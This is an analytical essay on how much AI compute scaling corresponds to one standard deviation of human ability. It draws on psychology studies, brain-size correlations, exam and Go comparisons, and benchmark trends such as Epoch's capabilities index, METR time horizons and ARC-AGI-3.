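Training can greatly increase the number of digits a person can recall. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reported in 1980 on a student who increased his span from seven digits to almost 80, about elevenfold, after more than 230 hours of practice. He was a keen runner, and he learned to store groups of digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record mile. His memory for other material did not improve much, and when the researchers switched to letters, his span fell back to about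 six.

One person can thus change by more than Wechsler's whole range, measured on a true ratio scale, with the same brain he was born with. The range in digit span looks narrow because most people never practise it. Very many people practise chess, music or mathematics, some for decades, and they differ enormously in skill from people who don't. Both sides in the dispute can find support in this, depending on whether they mean untrained capacities or trained skills.

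### Picking the odd one out

The 1960s experiment in which monkeys, chimpanzees and people learned to pick the odd one out lets us compare differences among people with differences between species. The gap between young children and the best human learners in the number of trials they needed is slightly smaller than the gap between monkeys and young children when measured as a difference (622 trials against 710), but much larger when measured as a ratio (5.5 against 1.9).

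The figures probably come from a 1968 study by Strong, Drash and Hedges. Thomas and Frost (1983) describe the study and its task in *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys*. In a simple oddity problem, the subject picks the odd one out of three objects, and the other two are identical. In the harder version that Strong and colleagues used, the other two are only more like each other than like the odd one. For example, they might both be red but differ in shape and size. A subject passed by choosing correctly 90% of the time in two consecutive 30-trial sessions.

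Only subjects who had already learned simpler oddity problems passed. The trial counts therefore measure how fast experienced subjects learned, and subjects without that training would have had no finite count. A 1961 experiment by Bernstein used an easier pass mark, 90% in a single session, and every subject passed. Apes took 530 to 640 trials and monkeys took 940 to 2,060. Bernstein's monkeys belonged to two species, but a twofold difference can also occur within a single species. Thomas and Frost's four squirrel monkeys needed between 520 and 1,200 trials to learn their first set of conceptual problems.

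How far apart species seem also depends on the task. In a 1960s experiment on simple oddity, monkeys and chimpanzees succeeded, but cats and raccoons were still no better than chance after 4,800 trials. Thomas and Frost suspect that the design partly caused these failures, because it used only nine different objects, so an object that earned a reward on one trial could be wrong on the next. With a different set of objects, the ratio between a monkey's learning speed and a cat's might be moderate instead of infinite. The experiments support the view that human learning speeds vary a lot compared with some differences between species, but I would not base a scale of intelligence on them.

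### Output

People differ far more in what they produce. According to Nautilus, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau ranked theorists on a logarithmic scale, where a physicist in one class had ten times the impact of one in the class below. He put Einstein at 0.5 and, late in life, himself at 2, which makes Einstein's impact about 32 times Landau's. These rankings are Landau's opinions, but counts of published work also show large differences.

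In a 1957 paper, William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, counted the publications of scientists at large research laboratories and found that the number per scientist roughly followed a log-normal curve. He suggested that publishing takes eight abilities, including finding a good problem, working on it, knowing when to stop, writing well and persisting after criticism, and that a scientist's output is proportional to the product of all eight. Someone 50% better than a colleague at each would publish about 26 times as much ($1.5^8$).

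In Shockley's model, output is more unequal if the same people are strong in all eight abilities. If each ability has a spread of 0.15, Wechsler's two people would differ by a factor of 2.4 on any one of them. The corresponding ratio for output is about 12 if the abilities are independent, because few people are then strong in all eight. It is about 1,050 if people who are strong in one are equally strong in all the others. The real ratio is presumably somewhere between these.

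In 2012, O'Boyle and Aguinis examined 198 samples covering more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and reported that a power law fitted better than a normal curve in 94% of the samples. Under a power law, the number of people who reach a given level of output falls by the same factor each time that level doubles.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied in 2014 that much of this came from the choice of measurements. Awards and articles in leading journals are rare, so most people have none or one, and the counts will be lopsided even if the underlying performance is not. Many of the samples also contained only people who had already succeeded in a competitive field. Beck and colleagues argued that the results look much more like a bell curve when researchers measure the whole range of workers on a broad set of tasks. That seems a fair criticism of the claim that job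 performance in general follows a power law, though the differences in publications and awards are still real.

A normal curve was also a weak alternative to test against, since almost any lopsided curve would fit such data better. In 2017, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley compared several kinds of curve on 229 samples, ranging from film directors to grocery checkers. A curve with an exponential tail fit best in about 75% of them. In an exponential tail, each fixed increase in output reduces the number of people by the same factor, whereas in a power law each doubling does. Such a curve is still lopsided, but extreme values are much rarer than under a power law.

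The difference between an exponential curve and a power law is small in a group of ordinary size but much larger across the world's population. Under a simple exponential curve, the most productive of 1,000 people produces about 10 times as much as the median person. Under a power law in which a quarter as many people reach each doubling of output, that person produces about 22 times as much as the median. For the most productive of eight billion people, the exponential curve gives about 33 times the median and the power law about 63,000 times.

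## How much scale corresponds to one standard deviation of human ability

To judge from an AI system's scale whether it will be outside the human range, we need to know how many standard deviations of human ability each additional order of magnitude of computation adds. We could try to estimate this from human brains, which also vary in size, but they vary so little that, under the usual scaling laws, people should all be about equally able.

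In *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, describes a mismatch between scaling laws and the differences in ability between people. If brains followed a scaling law in which ten times as many parameters halve the loss above the floor, a brain 20% larger than average, which is about 2 SD, would cut that part of the loss by only 5%. Halving it would take a brain ten times the average size, but human brain volume naturally varies by less than a factor of two. Yet Millidge observes that people 3 SD above the average in IQ produce most intellectual advances, while people 3 SD below it find even simple intellectual tasks very hard.

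### Possible explanations

Loss may be the wrong measure, because we can observe which tasks people can do but not their loss. If many tasks become solvable when loss is just above its floor, a tiny reduction in loss could let someone do many more tasks. Millidge suggests that this might exactly cancel the diminishing returns, so that the number of solvable tasks grows in proportion to the number of parameters. In the example above, the number of solvable tasks would have to grow tenfold each time the remaining loss halved. Something like this is plausible, because a learner picks up the common patterns first and the subtle ones last. But on its own, it would let a person with 20% more neurons solve only 20% more tasks, and people's achievements differ by far more than that.

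Alternatively, differences in human ability may be smaller than they look, because IQ tests leave out abilities that everyone has or no one has. Millidge thinks this is only part of the answer, since the ability to advance technology is important on any scale and only some people have it.

He gives more weight to harmful mutations, which could make a brain work worse without making it smaller. He guesses that they add noise to the brain's signals. Suppose one person gets each step of a thought right 99% of the time and another 97%. They will be almost equally good at recognising a cup, which takes roughly one step. On a puzzle with 50 steps, the first person succeeds 61% of the time and the second 22%. Noise would also explain why people with higher IQs tend to react faster, because a noisy brain has to collect signals for longer to respond accurately.

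Some forecasters use the size of the brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI needs. If Millidge is right about mutations, they are estimating the computation needed for a system more capable than any actual human.

Millidge also considers differences in architecture, which would change the constants of the scaling law. For a brain with 85 billion neurons, raising the exponent from 0.30 to 0.33 would halve the remaining loss, as would a tenfold increase in neurons. But he thinks that brain scans would probably have revealed such differences, and that architectures should come in distinct kinds rather than vary smoothly.

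A commenter proposed an explanation in between, that people differ slightly in settings such as how quickly a connection between neurons strengthens. AI developers call the equivalent settings hyperparameters, and a poor choice can ruin a training run. Millidge agreed that this was a better explanation than architecture. Another commenter compared people to training runs with every setting slightly randomised and some chips multiplying incorrectly. Such faults cancel out when we compare the averages of two species, so the effect of brain size is visible, but they can hide that effect when we compare two individuals.

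Millidge's best guess is that mutations and the large number of tasks near the floor explain most of the puzzle. So most of a human SD may have nothing to do with scale. We can still estimate from people how many OOMs of scale would make up for a one-SD deficit in ability, but the answer depends on what causes the deficit as well as on how ability improves with scale.

### Brain volume and IQ

The part of human variation that comes from brain size can at least be measured. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 454 estimates of the correlation between brain volume and IQ, from 194 samples totaling more than 26,000 people. Most reasonable ways of combining them gave a correlation in the mid-0.20s.

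Earlier estimates of the correlation between brain volume and intelligence had varied. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* cites a review of 24 brain-scan studies that found a correlation of 0.33 and a later review of 148 samples that found only 0.24. Publication bias may explain part of the decline, because researchers report strong correlations more often than weak ones. Lower-quality intelligence tests have the opposite effect, making the correlation look weaker. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a re-analysis of the 148 samples gave 0.31 for healthy adults and 0.39 when limited to studies with better tests.

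A single large sample avoids publication bias. Nave and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.19 among 13,608 UK Biobank participants, but they measured ability with one short reasoning test. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* notes that UK Biobank's original tests were not very reliable, which would weaken any correlation. A later analysis of 18,426 participants found a correlation of 0.28.

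A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variance in IQ. Someone whose brain is 1 SD larger than average has an expected IQ of 103.6. Among people with identical brain volumes, the standard deviation of IQ would still be 97% of what it is in the whole population.

It's also unclear how much of this small effect is causal. Men's brains are larger than women's on average, with little or no difference in average intelligence, so something else about the brain must compensate. Ageing shrinks the brain and lowers test scores, and harmful mutations might do both too. The genome-wide study found genes associated with both brain volume and intelligence, but this would happen whether larger brains raise intelligence or the same genes affect the two separately.

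### How many neurons make a genius

tickybob's forum post uses these figures to estimate how much computation separates a median person from the ablest person alive. It asks how much neuron counts would have to vary if they were the only cause of differences in intelligence.

1. The SD of neuron counts in the human cortex is between 10% and 17% of the average. tickybob takes 17%.
2. Differences in brain volume, which roughly track neuron counts, account for 5% to 15% of the variation in intelligence. tickybob takes 5%.
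3. Accounting for 5% of the variation means a correlation of $\sqrt{0.05} = 0.224$. For neurons to produce all of the variation, their SD would have to be $1/0.224 = 4.47$ times as large, or 76% of the average.
4. The ablest of ten billion people should be about 6.5 SD above the average, and so would have $1 + 0.76 \times 6.5 = 5.9$ times the average number of these "effective neurons".
5. A language model with six times the parameters needs about 36 times the training computation, or 1.5 OOMs.

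On this estimate, the distance from a median person to a world-historical genius is slightly less than the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-4. tickybob infers that AI would take at most a few years to go from human level to far beyond it.

The calculation assumes that each SD adds the same number of neurons. This assumption can't hold at an SD of 76%, because anyone more than 1.3 SD below the average, about 9% of people, would have a negative number of effective neurons.

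If each SD instead multiplies the number of neurons by the same factor, nobody has a negative number of them. tickybob did not work out this version, but it requires only that one change. An ordinary SD multiplies the neuron count by 1.17, and the most able person is $6.5 \times 4.47 = 29$ of these steps above the median. That person therefore has $1.17^{29}$, or about 96, times the median number of effective neurons. A model scaled up to match would need about 9,000 times the computation, which is 4 OOMs instead of 1.5.

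tickybob says the conclusions don't depend much on which figure one picks from the range in step 2. That is roughly true if the steps add and quite wrong if they multiply, as the table shows. The choice of SD in step 1 matters in much the same way.

| SD of neuron count | Share of variation explained | Computation, median to genius (adding) | Computation, median to genius (multiplying) |
|---|---|---|---|
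| 17% | 5% | 35 times | 9,000 times |
| 17% | 15% | 15 times | 190 times |
| 10% | 5% | 15 times | 260 times |
| 10% | 15% | 7 times | 25 times |

Doubts about causation add to the uncertainty. If only half of the 0.224 correlation comes from neurons raising intelligence, and the SD is 17%, the genius needs about 120 times the computation on the additive version and nearly 8 orders of magnitude more on the multiplicative one.

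The choice between adding and multiplying matters even more above the human range. A further tenfold increase in computation allows about 3.2 times as many parameters. On the additive version, using tickybob's figures, this takes a system from 5.9 to 18.8 times the median number of neurons, a gain of 17 SD. On the multiplicative version, the gain is only 1.6 SD. We should therefore expect AI to leave the human range very quickly if the additive version is right, but to progress steadily if the multiplicative one is. tickybob defended adding by arguing that intelligence test scores follow a bell curve, but they do so because test publishers scale them to fit one.

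Raphael Roche, commenting on the post, objected that training takes a language model's abilities from nothing to very high without changing its number of artificial neurons. He expects most human differences to come from how neurons are connected. This is a fair objection to treating the result as a measurement of people. The exercise still shows how little we can infer from a modest correlation and a modest spread in brain size about how much scale corresponds to one standard deviation of ability.

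### Exchange rates from exams, contests and Go

We can estimate this more directly from AI systems, because we know roughly how much their scale increased and can compare their scores with people's. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he thinks differed by 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude in effective compute. He converted each model's percentile among human test-takers into standard deviations.

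| Exam | Gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| SAT, reading and mathematics | 0.5 SD |
| GRE, quantitative | 1.0 SD |
| LSAT | 1.2 SD |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 SD |
| AP calculus | 1.9 SD |

The average gain is 1.2 standard deviations (SD), or between 0.8 and 1.2 SD per order of magnitude. The exam takers are not representative of the population. Law school applicants, for example, probably vary less in verbal reasoning than adults in general, so one SD among them may be a smaller difference in ability than one SD among all adults.

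Greenblatt found a similar rate for three of OpenAI's later models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. Each was about 1 SD better than the one before on the programming contest site Codeforces and on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the computation of o1, and Greenblatt guesses that the earlier step was similar. But he is counting only the computation spent on reinforcement learning, a stage that trains the model on whether its answers to problems are right. If this stage was a small share of the total, a tenfold increase in it raised the total by much less than an OOM. Gains may also have been unusually easy because developers had only just begun to scale up this stage.

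Go gives a higher rate. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned only by playing against itself. Greenblatt read its progress off a published graph of one training run. Its Elo rating was 2,400 after about 15 hours, around the level of the thousandth-best human player, and 4,000 after about 40 hours, somewhat better than the best human player. If between 100,000 and a million people play Go seriously, that is a gain of about 1.9 SD for less than three times the computation, or around 4 SD per OOM.

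Greenblatt gives several reasons to think this estimate is too high. It compares two points in a single training run, and training procedures often make a network improve quickly late in a run, which makes the comparison a poor guide to what a separate, smaller run would have achieved. The final version of AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and seems to have needed more computation to reach the same ratings. The program also searches through possible moves before each turn, and he thinks the rate might be closer to 1 SD per OOM without that search. He settles on 2 to 4 SD per OOM.

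His highest figure comes from brain size. If an SD of brain volume is 12%, a tenfold larger brain is 20 SD above the average. Multiplying by a correlation of 0.3 with IQ gives 6 SD of intelligence per OOM of size. But a tenfold larger AI model is normally trained on about ten times as much data, so it needs 100 times the training computation. This halves the rate to 3 SD per OOM of computation.

This is the multiplicative version of tickybob's calculation with different inputs. With tickybob's 17% and 0.224, the rate falls from 3 SD per OOM to 1.6. Greenblatt acknowledges that the correlation may also overstate the effect of size. But the comparison could understate the returns to scaling both model size and data, because developers can give a larger model more data, while a person with a larger brain doesn't get more years of experience. Greenblatt gives the brain estimate little weight,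 but it raises his overall figure slightly, to about 1.2 SD per OOM.

That figure is for an OOM of effective compute that also provides three times as many copies of the system and 1.25 times the speed. The rate might be somewhat higher if developers put everything into quality instead. The figure is also a guess about systems that have already matched the best people and taken over AI research, and nobody has data on that stage.

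### Test results since GPT-4

Newer comparisons with people give about the same rate as the old exams. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, GPT-4 Turbo scored better than 43% of expert virologists and o3 better than 94%, a difference of 1.7 SD. OpenAI released the two models 17 months apart. If effective compute was growing by 1 to 1.5 OOMs a year, the gain was 0.8 to 1.2 SD per OOM.

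The forum post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* cites Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project, which gives AI models IQ questions that should not have appeared in their training data. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by the middle of 2026. The post puts this rise at 15 to 20 points a year, or 0.7 to 1.3 SD per OOM assuming the same growth in effective compute.

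However, the post argues that the true rate is much higher, around 50 IQ points per OOM, or 3.3 SD. AI models' scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) typically rise from 10% to 90% over about one OOM of effective compute. A person's chance of answering a particular IQ question correctly typically rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. If the two transitions correspond, one OOM is worth 50 points, and the range from 3 SD below the average to 3 SD above it covers slightly less than 2 OOMs, compared with 5 at Greenblatt's rate. According to the post, its figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

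The comparison between a whole benchmark and a single question is the weak point. Benchmark designers choose how much their questions vary in difficulty, and a benchmark with both very easy and very hard questions takes longer to complete. A commenter similarly objected that the shape of these curves mostly reflects how people design tests. The post's author suggests a much better experiment, measuring how quickly people and AI models improve on the same unpublished questions, but knows of nobody who has done it properly.

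The post treats the TrackingAI figure as a lower bound because AI abilities are uneven. If some questions are much easier for a model than for people and others are much harder, its score starts to rise early and finishes late, so its progress through the range of human scores looks slow. This is a good reason to distrust the figure as a measure of progress on any single skill. But the abilities that improve slowly also matter for judging when a system will exceed people at a whole profession.

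Even at 50 points per OOM, some popular figures, such as an IQ of 1,000, look unrealistic. Getting there from 100 would take 18 OOMs. The post estimates that chip efficiency can improve by only about 5 OOMs before reaching a physical limit on heat, and expects silicon chips to stop improving well before then. Even if chips gained all 5, and better methods added the 5 that the post guesses they might, the other 8 would have to come from more power and more chips. At 1.2 SD per OOM, the same increase would take 50 OOMs, more than anyone could build. This is not an argument against Claim B, which requires only an ability a few SD above the best people.

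*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* questions whether benchmark scores can measure returns to scale. A higher score shows that one model is better than another, but a small rise could reflect an enormous gain in capability or a trivial one. Converting scores to human SDs doesn't solve this problem, because an SD is also defined by people's ranks.

The amount of scale is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collected estimates of how much training methods improve each year, ranging from 1.1 times to 300 times, though it considers "several times" most plausible. Combined with fivefold annual growth in computation, the two extremes give 0.7 and 3.2 OOMs of effective compute a year. A steady gain of 1 SD a year would then be 1.4 SD per OOM at the low extreme and 0.3 SD per OOM at the high extreme.

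### Counting past the best person

Within the human range, a standard deviation corresponds to a change in rank among real people. Greenblatt illustrates this with a profession of two million people whose ability follows a normal curve.

| Position | Rank | Improvement in rank over 1 SD lower |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1,000,000 | |
| 1 SD above | 317,000 | 3 times |
| 2 SD above | 45,500 | 7 times |
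| 3 SD above | 2,700 | 17 times |
| 4 SD above | 63 | 43 times |
| 5 SD above | best of about 2 Earths | 110 times |
| 6 SD above | best of about 500 Earths | 290 times |
| 7 SD above | best of about 400,000 Earths | 770 times |

The later rows are for the best person across many hypothetical copies of the Earth, each with its own two million professionals.

Greenblatt also considers a model in which each OOM improves a system's rank by a constant factor of 20, for example from 1,000th to 50th. At 1.2 SD per OOM, this means a twelvefold improvement in rank per SD, so the two models give the same rate of progress at around 2 SD above the median. Higher up, each further SD requires a larger improvement in rank than the last, so each OOM adds fewer SDs under the constant-factor model.

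The two rates give considerably different results after 6 OOMs. At 1.2 SD per OOM, systems end up about 11 SD above the median and 6 SD above the best person, as in the earlier example. If rank improves 20-fold per OOM, a system that starts as the hundredth-best in its field ends up as capable as the best person among the populations of about 640,000 Earths. That is 7 SD above the median, but only 2 SD above the best person alive. Both results are outside the human range, as claim B requires.

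Greenblatt thinks constant improvements in rank may fit progress better around the level of the best people, where AI has historically improved more slowly than a constant number of SDs would predict. Above that level, he expects SDs to fit better. In Go, for example, he thinks the best program that developers could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that it might be 3 to 8 OOMs beyond the point where programs first beat the best human. If rank improves 20-fold per OOM, matching the best player from a billion Earths takes about 7 OOMs. So the example counts against the rank model only if the distance is in the lower part of his range, and the billion-Earths figure is itself a guess.

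Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have used similar units to define AI systems far more capable than people. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a superintelligent AI researcher by doublings of skill. If the best researcher at a company is four times as good as the median one (two doublings), the AI has to be four doublings better than the best researcher, or 16 times as good. Eight months later, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) used SDs instead. The AI's lead over the best researcher must be twice the best researcher's lead over the median. If the best researcher is 3 SD above the median, the AI has to be 9 SD above the median.

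Under a normal distribution, only about one person in $10^{19}$ would be that good, so the definition asks us to imagine drawing as many researchers as needed from parallel Earths to work out the AI's percentile. An artificial superintelligence must have the same kind of lead over the best people at virtually every cognitive task. If the best professional is 5 SD above the median, that means 15 SD.

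The rate at which AI gains these SDs is an important input to the forecast, especially for research taste, the AI Futures Project's term for skill in choosing experiments and learning from them. The forecasters estimate this rate from how quickly past AI systems moved through the human range on various measures. They assume that each SD multiplies taste by the same factor and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. That makes the factor about 1.5 per SD, so a system 9 SD above the median would have around 45 times the median researcher's taste.

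In the central case, if only taste improved after AI took over AI research, each doubling of the speed-up that AI brings to research would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings would get faster instead. A fairly small change in the number of SDs gained per OOM can therefore determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. But both results assume that this number is constant, so neither involves the kind of threshold that claim C requires.

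Nobody knows whether the rate stays constant that far out. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably ends at 7 to 9 SD above the median because of physical limits on the brain. He suggests that more computation could still push the underlying cause of the variation past the human limit. This makes sense if the cause is something like the number of neurons, which developers can increase in an AI system as far as their budgets allow. It makes much less sense if, as Millidge suspects, people differ largely because of harmful mutations. In the earlier example, where people carry 100 harmful mutations on average with an SD of 10, someone with none is 10 SD above the average, which is the highest possible position on that scale.

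## How AI systems have moved through the human range

On several tasks, AI systems have gone from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. AI Impacts (2020) gives the dates when AI systems reached each level on five tasks.

| Task | Beginner level | "Superhuman" level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
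| Go | 1987 or earlier | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The dates for the beginner level are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts an Elo rating of about 800 as a beginner's and takes the date from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) notes that IBM showed a program to its shareholders at around that time and that the share price rose by 15 points, which weakly suggests that the program could play. For StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) relies on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. For ImageNet, a test that allows five guesses at what a photograph shows, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range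 in ImageNet* (2020) set the beginner level by having five people try it. They got 74% to 89% right, with a median of 81%.

"Superhuman" also means something different for each task. In chess, it means that the best program has a higher rating than the best person. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts uses 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902 and the highest human rating was 2,851, because winning one match doesn't show that a player is stronger overall. In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses the year in which AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, and a newer version then beat that AlphaGo in 89 of 100 games.

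The StarCraft study stops at a high professional level. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a player who had apparently finished 13th in that year's championship series, and its strength depends on whether the rules let it give commands faster than a person can. For ImageNet, the top of the human range is one trained annotator who mislabelled 5.1% of the pictures. People don't train from childhood to label photographs, so the three years AI took to cross the range in ImageNet probably cover much less of human ability than the 49 years it took in chess, where the top of the range is the world champion.

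### Why years are a poor measure of distance

If computers doubled in speed every two years, they became about 24 million times faster between 1957 and 2006, or 7.4 OOMs. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared versions of the chess program Stockfish at different speeds, and attributed 30% to 50% of the gain in ratings to computation and the rest to better algorithms. If the same split held from 1957 on, crossing the human range in chess took roughly 15 to 25 OOMs of effective compute. At the recent growth rate of 1 to 1.5 OOMs a year, the same distance would take 10 to 25 years instead of 49.

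By this crude estimate, crossing the human range in chess took about 15 to 25 OOMs. Greenblatt's rate implies 5 for the range from 3 SD below the average to 3 SD above it, and his figures for Go imply far fewer than 5. An OOM apparently improves ability by very different amounts in different tasks, or with different methods.

Funding also changed. Hobbyists and academics wrote most of the early Go and StarCraft programs, while AlphaGo and AlphaStar came from a Google-owned laboratory. Machines may take 20 years to cross even a narrow human range if hardly anyone works on the task during that time.

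Progress was slower in detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from pictures of the back of the eye. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, automated systems started just below the level of an individual expert and took around ten years to reach it, more than three times as long as AI took to cross the whole human range on ImageNet.

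The sample is also skewed towards games. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, an index of these studies, lists four games and one medical task. Games are convenient to study because they have winners and often ratings, but the human range in them is wide because some people practise for decades and others barely try. The long time AI took to cross that range may therefore be due more to the nature of games than to the nature of intelligence.

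### Did progress in chess speed up near the top?

Chess programs' ratings now extend well above the best human player's, so we can check whether progress changed pace at that level. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* adds a midpoint, a 1984 chess computer rated 1,631.

| Period | Change in the best program's rating | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1984 | 800 to 1,631 | 31 |
| 1984–2006 | 1,631 to 2,902 | 58 |
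| 2006–2020 | 2,902 to 3,558 | 47 |

Progress was fastest inside the human range, with no marked change at the top of it. I wouldn't make much of the difference between 58 and 47, because the first rating is little better than a guess and ratings above the best person come mostly from programs playing each other. But a sudden rise just above the human level would be hard to miss.

This slope is measured over time, but claim C is about scale. The 1984 machine ran at 4 MHz, the leading program of 2005 at 1,200 MHz and the leading program of 2020 at 3,600 MHz. Clock speed rose 300-fold in the first interval and threefold in the second. Newer processors do much more in each cycle, so these figures understate the later growth in computation. Even so, the ratings could have a rather different shape if plotted against computation instead of time.

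### A broad index of language models

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, is the closest thing language models have to a chess rating. As Globaia explains, its units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 serve as reference points at 130 and 150, and a score is meaningful only when compared with another.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Among non-reasoning models, the best score rose by 6 points a year. The faster rate has held steady, at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

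The index compares models only with each other, so it has no human level marked on it, but we can relate a few scores to human performance. The model o3, which did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions about their own field, has an index score of 147. The record passed 147 in April 2025, in the middle of the steady stretch, and kept rising at the same rate.

Someone who expects a threshold might, however, point to the bend in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves that bend upward did almost as well on individual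 measures, so the exact shape is uncertain. The date is also uncertain, since another Epoch AI analysis puts the bend in April 2024, with the pace rising from about 8 points a year to 15.

A change in training method seems to explain the acceleration better than a threshold in ability. Developers had begun using reinforcement learning much more heavily, and it works best when a computer can check the answer. The three measures that sped up draw mainly on mathematics and programming, where checking is easy. The fourth, WeirdML, did not speed up. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not been training for. A threshold in general ability should have affected all four measures, although the comparison is weak because only about a year of WeirdML data predates the change.

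### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI capability in human working time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, and times them. A model's 50% time horizon is how long these professionals take on tasks that the model has an even chance of completing.

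Horizons have grown exponentially, and faster in recent years. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to October 2024, when the best models still failed more than half of the tasks that take a professional an hour. The acceleration therefore did not begin at the top of the human range.

It is hard to say where the top of the human range is on this measure. Longer tasks are harder for models, but a competent professional can finish a 12-hour task by working for 12 hours. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model is better or worse than any particular percentage of people.

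The other difficulty is that METR is running out of tasks. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less. A model that completes nearly all of them could have a horizon of 15 hours or 50. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces METR's estimates for two models released three months apart:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
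|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours | 70 minutes |

The 2.4-fold growth in the 50% horizon is weak evidence of a leap, because the 80% horizon grew only 1.4-fold and the interval around the 12-hour estimate is very wide. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. We can't tell from these tasks whether progress has sped up sharply since then.

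### A leap on one test

The most dramatic rise of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI agent into unfamiliar games without instructions and leaves it to work out the rules and the goal by playing (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra's performance a "meaningful step change" in a comment that OpenAI published with the model.

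News reports often gave an even larger figure, 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and Astra scored 99.9% with it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared this score with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, 34 points more than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for Sol. Better memory can thus produce a jump in scores without any increase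 in the model's scale.

Even the like-for-like rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is less abrupt than it looks, because of how scores on a single test behave. Epoch AI built its mathematics index on a standard formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and ability rises in equal steps from −5 to −2.5, 0 and 2.5, the chance of success goes from 0.7% to 8%, 50% and 92%. Although ability rises steadily, the score barely changes at first and then jumps.

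We can check whether this explains the ARC-AGI-3 scores by comparing them with the broad index. The first four index values come from Epoch AI's data, and the last comes from its later page on GPT-6 Astra. The 1.5% comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model (release in 2026) | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 0.5% | 155.0 |
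| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | 1.5% | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 161.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | 161.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 167 |

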